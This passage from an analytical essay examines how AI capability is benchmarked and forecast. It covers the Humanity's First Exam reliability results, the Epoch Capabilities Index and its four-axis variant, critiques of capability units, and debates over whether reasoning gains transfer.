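Humanity's First Exam covers the opposite end of the scale. Kelly and colleagues started from embarrassing mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions, each aimed at a single skill. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. (The answer is four.)

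The exam has 136 groups of four variants, and three scores for the five best models give very different impressions:

| Requirement | Result for the top five models |
|---|---|
| Answer a question correctly on a single try | 96–98% |
| Solve a group when allowed four tries | 100% |
| Solve a group on all four tries | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

The last requirement means sixteen correct answers in a row, four for each variant. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would manage this in only 61% (0.97¹⁶) of the groups. The actual average is about 86%, so the mistakes must cluster. About 3% of the answers are wrong, and all of these are in the 14% or so of groups that the models fail, so the models get roughly one answer in five wrong within those groups. They can usually answer even these questions.

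Weaker models had far larger gaps. One solved nearly every group when allowed four tries but only 18.6% of them on all four.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), written by an early user of Claude Fable 5.2, argues that the model's unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This claim and the exam results can both be right, because the exam consists of questions that models had already got wrong. It therefore greatly overstates how often someone would meet such an error in ordinary use.

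### Knowledge, reasoning or neither?

Lack of knowledge can explain very few of these failures. The questions require no expertise, and a model that names the letters' colours correctly three times out of four has learned the names of the colours.

Poor reasoning doesn't explain most of the errors well either. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception, the source of 73% of the wrong answers, than with text and symbols. If the models had seen the mugs correctly but reasoned badly about them, more reasoning should have helped about as much as it did elsewhere. GPT-5 also did much better with text than with images in the box-searching test, which again suggests that poor reasoning wasn't the main problem.

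The other 27% are a mixture. The text questions include 13 groups in which the model must follow a strict instruction that goes against its usual way of answering, and eight in which it must manipulate symbols by a rule and ignore their meaning. Models can do both, and extra reasoning helps, so they seem to be carrying out learned procedures unreliably. Even if these errors count as failures of reasoning, they are hardly failures of novel reasoning.

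The exam is poorly suited to finding failures of novel reasoning. It has only two groups of questions on cause and effect and none on analogies, although analogies were a planned category and the one closest to tests of fluid ability. The 73% figure also depends on how many of the exam's questions involve pictures, so it is not an estimate of how often perception causes errors in general.

Even so, two dimensions are too few. A profile needs at least a separate score for perception, because a model could score near the top for both knowledge and reasoning and still miscount the mugs. Astra's misread experiment suggests another possible dimension, the ability to judge one's own work without an outside check. The evidence for that is thinner because it comes from a handful of tasks at one organization, and good judgement may turn out to depend on reasoning.

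### Does reliability need its own score?

If a model's perception is only just good enough for a question, we should expect it to fail occasionally, as in an item response model. Inconsistency therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks a separate ability called reliability, though Kelly and colleagues treat reliability as something that ordinary benchmarks miss.

If consistency were a separate dimension, models with the same accuracy on a single try would differ widely in consistency. The top five models show little sign of this. Their error rates range from about 2% to 4%, and they fail 7.6% to 19.5% of groups. If the most accurate model is also the most consistent, halving the error rate goes with slightly more than halving the share of failed groups, roughly what accuracy alone would predict.

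Reliability is therefore better understood as a stricter way to score each ability than as a separate ability. The stricter score still matters to anyone who wants to give a model a whole job. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, independently of the others, will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

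## Do separate knowledge and reasoning scores improve forecasts?

The simplest way to forecast whether a future model will be able to do a whole job is to give each existing model one overall score and extend the trend. Separate scores for knowledge and reasoning should give a better forecast if the job depends mainly on one of them. But each extra score has its own error, so using more scores can also make a forecast worse.

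### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It applies the item response formula described earlier to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

*C* is the language model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, called discrimination in the earlier formula. A computer finds the values that best match all the known scores together. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as scores from other models link those benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any steady rise over time comes from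 the scores.

The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Its scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. One is ARC-AGI, and the other is WeirdML, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code:

| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
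|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point rise in the index adds 20 percentage points to one score and 47 to the other.

### How accurate is a single score?

On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variance on average, and on those with more than 40 it explained 81%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to these same scores, so the percentages measure how well one number summarizes known results. The formula would probably do worse at forecasting new ones.

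METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In a harder test, Ho and colleagues also used about 60% of the models to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variance. The median single benchmark with enough data explained 62%, so combining many benchmarks helped.

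Some of the index's errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. This pattern resembles the "Claudiness" component described earlier. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may have a low index even if it is very capable in its own field.

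Epoch therefore also publishes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the calculation keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but estimates a model's capability only from benchmarks in that field. The cybersecurity index also adds benchmarks of its own. These indexes would reveal that a model is unusually good at mathematics, but not whether it knows more mathematics than other models or reasons better with what it knows.

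### Extending the trend

Among models that set a record on release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended this trend to October 2028, but warned that a slowdown in computing power or AI's contribution to AI research could change it.

The line has predicted scores well so far. On the current scale, 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 to 16 points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet defines the 130-point mark. GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in autumn 2026, about as predicted. But in the last six months of that period, the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100%. A forecaster could have predicted the index correctly without foreseeing this jump.

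Extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models were about to appear. Ho and colleagues chose that date because it was close to the worst case. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined this change by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and measuring how well each predicted later results, mainly those up to six months ahead. On three of four measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best forecasts. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upward did nearly as well, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

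Knowing how developers had trained a model therefore improved forecasts of its overall score, but this is different from scoring knowledge and reasoning separately within each model. The three measures also consisted mainly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers during training. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared.

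### When do two scores beat one?

An invented example shows what an overall score can hide. Suppose a language model has a knowledge score *K* and a reasoning score *R*, both equal to 1, and an index averages the two. Its developer then improves only its reasoning, so that *K* = 1 and *R* = 3, and the index rises from 1 to 2. On any test with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, the index predicts σ(2 − 1), or 73%. The true scores depend on what each test requires:

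| Weights on the test | Ability that counts | True score | Predicted from the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 knowledge, 0.1 reasoning | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.5 each | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.1 knowledge, 0.9 reasoning | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 | 86% | 73% |

The model scored 50% on all three tests before the improvement. Someone who relied on the index would expect a gain of 23 points on the first test, but the actual gain is 5 points.

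If knowledge and reasoning had both risen to 2, the index would have predicted every test result correctly. Separate scores are useful only when the two abilities change by different amounts, and in most samples of models they have largely changed together.

The scores must also be accurate enough. Suppose *K* and *R* each have a standard error of *e*, and the errors are independent. For the first test, the average squared error in the ability that counts is:

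- from the index: 0.5*e*² + 0.16(*K* − *R*)²
- from separate scores: 0.82*e*²

Averaging the scores cancels some of the random error but loses the gap between the abilities. Separate scores give better forecasts only if the gap is larger than about 1.4*e*, where *e* is the standard error. Here the gap is 2, so the standard error must be below about 1.4. With a gap of 0.5, it would have to be below about 0.35, which takes many more test results for each model.

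Weighted sums also assume that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A job that needs both at once might follow a product instead:

chance of success = σ(*K* − 1) × σ(*R* − 1)

The improvement in reasoning would then raise the chance of success from 25% to 44%. Without more knowledge, even perfect reasoning could not raise it above 50%, a limit that no single index could show.

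### From three components to four axes

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto made forecasts from several components in 2024, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's performance from the computation used in training. To find one, a developer usually trains a series of small models. Ruan and colleagues instead used about 100 models that were already public, and linked them through principal components of their benchmark scores:

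*S* = θ log *F* + ν

expected score on a new task = σ(β · *S* + *a*)

*S* is the list of a model's component scores, and *F* is the amount of computation used to train it. Each family of models has its own θ and ν, because some developers get better results from the same amount of computation. β gives the weight of each component on the new task, and *a* sets the task's difficulty.

Three components captured about 97% of the variance. The first was general performance, the second, which is fairly close to a reasoning score, emphasized mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. The method used results on simpler benchmarks to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do on tasks that require many steps and tools. But all of these models are now old, and the first equation requires training details that leading companies rarely publish. Ho and colleagues avoid that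 problem by making no assumption about computation, but their method produces only a single score.

A version of the Epoch index from August 2026 combines the two approaches. It gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark four positive weights:

expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*)

Here *d* is the difficulty and *g* is the score from guessing. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. People were the main reason for adding axes. Most people find ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both.

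The designers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, a visual physics test |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Tests of chemistry and biology, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | Long programming tasks and freelance work |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ |

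The second axis contains both knowledge and reasoning, so the two axes don't separate them. The first axis may reflect vision as much as fluid ability, since its benchmarks consist of grids and pictures.

The data alone could not determine the axes. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six for each test-taker, and repeated runs of the program found different axes. The designers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each new model in a series probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently from the other six. A variant in which every ability is necessary, as in the product above, never reached a stable solution.

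### Do the extra axes predict better?

The four-axis version predicts missing scores much better than a single axis does. When the designers left out some scores and predicted them from the rest, its advantage was about 30 times the margin of error. Most of the gain came from the axes, and only about a tenth came from the two assumptions.

This is the strongest evidence so far that more than one score helps, since the gains in Zhu's and Kearns's tests were small or uncertain. But the new comparison includes people, and a single axis fits people especially badly, so the gain for language models alone may be much smaller. And predicting a missing score for an existing model is easier than predicting the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet. The most direct test of whether extra axes improve forecasts would use later releases, which the designers list as future work.

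The axes lead to different forecasts. In the six runs that agreed, the best models had already passed every group of people on the scientific axis by August 2026. On the fluid axis, they would match individual experts by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. In the other four runs, the best models were still below the average person on the fluid axis. The overall index does not show these differences, but the disagreement between runs makes the dates very uncertain.

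### Does capability have equal units?

Extending a trend line assumes that a step of a given size represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense.

With a slope of 1, the index formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. These sizes come from the S-shaped curve, and the data don't show that the second gain is twice the first. Lewis grants that using another reasonable curve would make little difference to the overall picture. The more serious assumption is that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, whether it tests chess or chemistry. Without that assumption, the scores can rank models but can't reliably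 measure the gaps between them.

Time horizons have natural units, but treating them as a direct measure of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. That 426-minute gain from one minor update would count as more progress than the whole previous history of AI. On a logarithmic scale the same update looks ordinary, so whether progress looks steady or explosive depends on the scale.

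Lewis also suspects that the acceleration of 2024 is partly an effect of the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared around the same time as reasoning models, and most of them test mathematics, programming and multistep reasoning. Their slopes in the index are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. In the invented example, an index that put 80% of its weight on reasoning would give the same improved model 2.6 instead of 2. Lewis calls the steeper slopes far from conclusive evidence, because the newer benchmarks may distinguish better between models, which the formula can allow for. WeirdML's steady line is compatible with both Lewis's explanation and Epoch's.

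One commenter on *General capability* replied that the positive correlations among benchmarks, and between the index and time horizons, partly validate a general scale. Lewis agreed, but only for the claim that a model with a higher score will usually do better. Another commenter proposed treating capability as multidimensional. That would help with a model that is good at one thing and bad at another, but every dimension would still need its own unit. If the invented reasoning scale used units half as large, *R* would be 6 and the average would be 3.5. The predictions from separate scores would stay the same, because each test's weight on reasoning would halve.

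The objection therefore applies most strongly to claims about the speed of progress and to averages of unlike abilities. A forecast that a model will score 80% on a named benchmark can be checked whatever the units mean. But making that forecast by extending a line requires choosing a scale, and a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another. Lewis recommends arguing about concrete outcomes instead, and considers economic measures such as revenue and employment the least bad summary.

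### If progress follows the training data

Forecasts also depend on how far improvement in one kind of work carries over to others. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence?* describes a scenario in which it carries over poorly. In this scenario, models have some fluid intelligence, but it is weak for their level of skill and improves slowly. Most progress comes from more training data on the specific task. Human-written text may run short between 2026 and 2032, so companies would have to produce data field by field. This is easy for mathematics, programming and digital games, but slow and very expensive for medicine.

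The author thinks there is about a 20% chance that this seriously slows progress compared with the median forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That is not the probability that models are mostly crystallized, because progress could still be fast if they were. AI research is rich in data, and companies train models for it directly. The author expects better tools for AI research to eventually produce systems with strong fluid intelligence, probably quite soon.

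On the opposing view, a model that practises reasoning on checkable problems learns general skills, such as splitting up a problem and noticing its own mistakes, and can use them elsewhere. The two views agree about some results and disagree about others:

| | If progress follows training data | If reasoning gains transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | Fast progress | Fast progress |
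| Fields with little data and no automatic check | Slow progress | Progress soon after |
| New games in which familiar strategies fail | Poor results | Good results |
| Tasks that take people months | Weak, because examples are rare | Improve along with shorter tasks |

As the first row shows, the most impressive results do little to decide between the two views. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took exceptional reasoning, but in a field where a computer can check every step, so it is consistent with both views.

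New games are more informative, and the scenario's author proposed them as a test. The results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the strongest version of the scenario, though practice on similar games may have helped the models. Chess provides older evidence of the same kind. The author points out that models have become much better at chess, although the number of chess games in their training data probably changed little after 2023.

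Other results fit the scenario better. Mantell and Stewart reported in July 2026 that models seemed to struggle to learn from experience on EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game. This result predates GPT-6 Astra, so it may be out of date. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work that autumn, the leading ones did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgement. Epoch also cautions that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is hard to check.

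Overall, the evidence favours partial transfer. Models now handle some unfamiliar problems better than training data on the specific task can fully explain. But their lead in mathematics and programming is what we would expect if practice still matters a great deal.

### From mathematics to other work

Forecasters disagree about how much to conclude from the advances in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change.

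Rapid progress in AI research requires less transfer between skills than matching the best experts in every field. Much of AI research resembles mathematics and programming in that a computer can score the result, for example by measuring how well a new model predicts text. Rapid progress there would be likely even if skills transferred poorly. Matching the best experts in every field requires either much wider transfer or AI systems doing research that find a way around the lack of data.

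The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate two weeks after Patel's announcement, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for automating all work was 2040. Erdil and Patel disagree less than their dates suggest, because automating all work is harder than matching experts. A date of 2040 is consistent with mathematical skill transferring slowly, but also with reasoning transferring well while other obstacles delay automation.

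Separate scores could help settle this dispute. If reasoning transfers, a model's reasoning score should predict its success even in fields where it has had little training. Otherwise, the amount of training data in each field should be the better predictor. Neither the Epoch index nor its four-axis version allows this comparison, because neither measures what a model was trained on.
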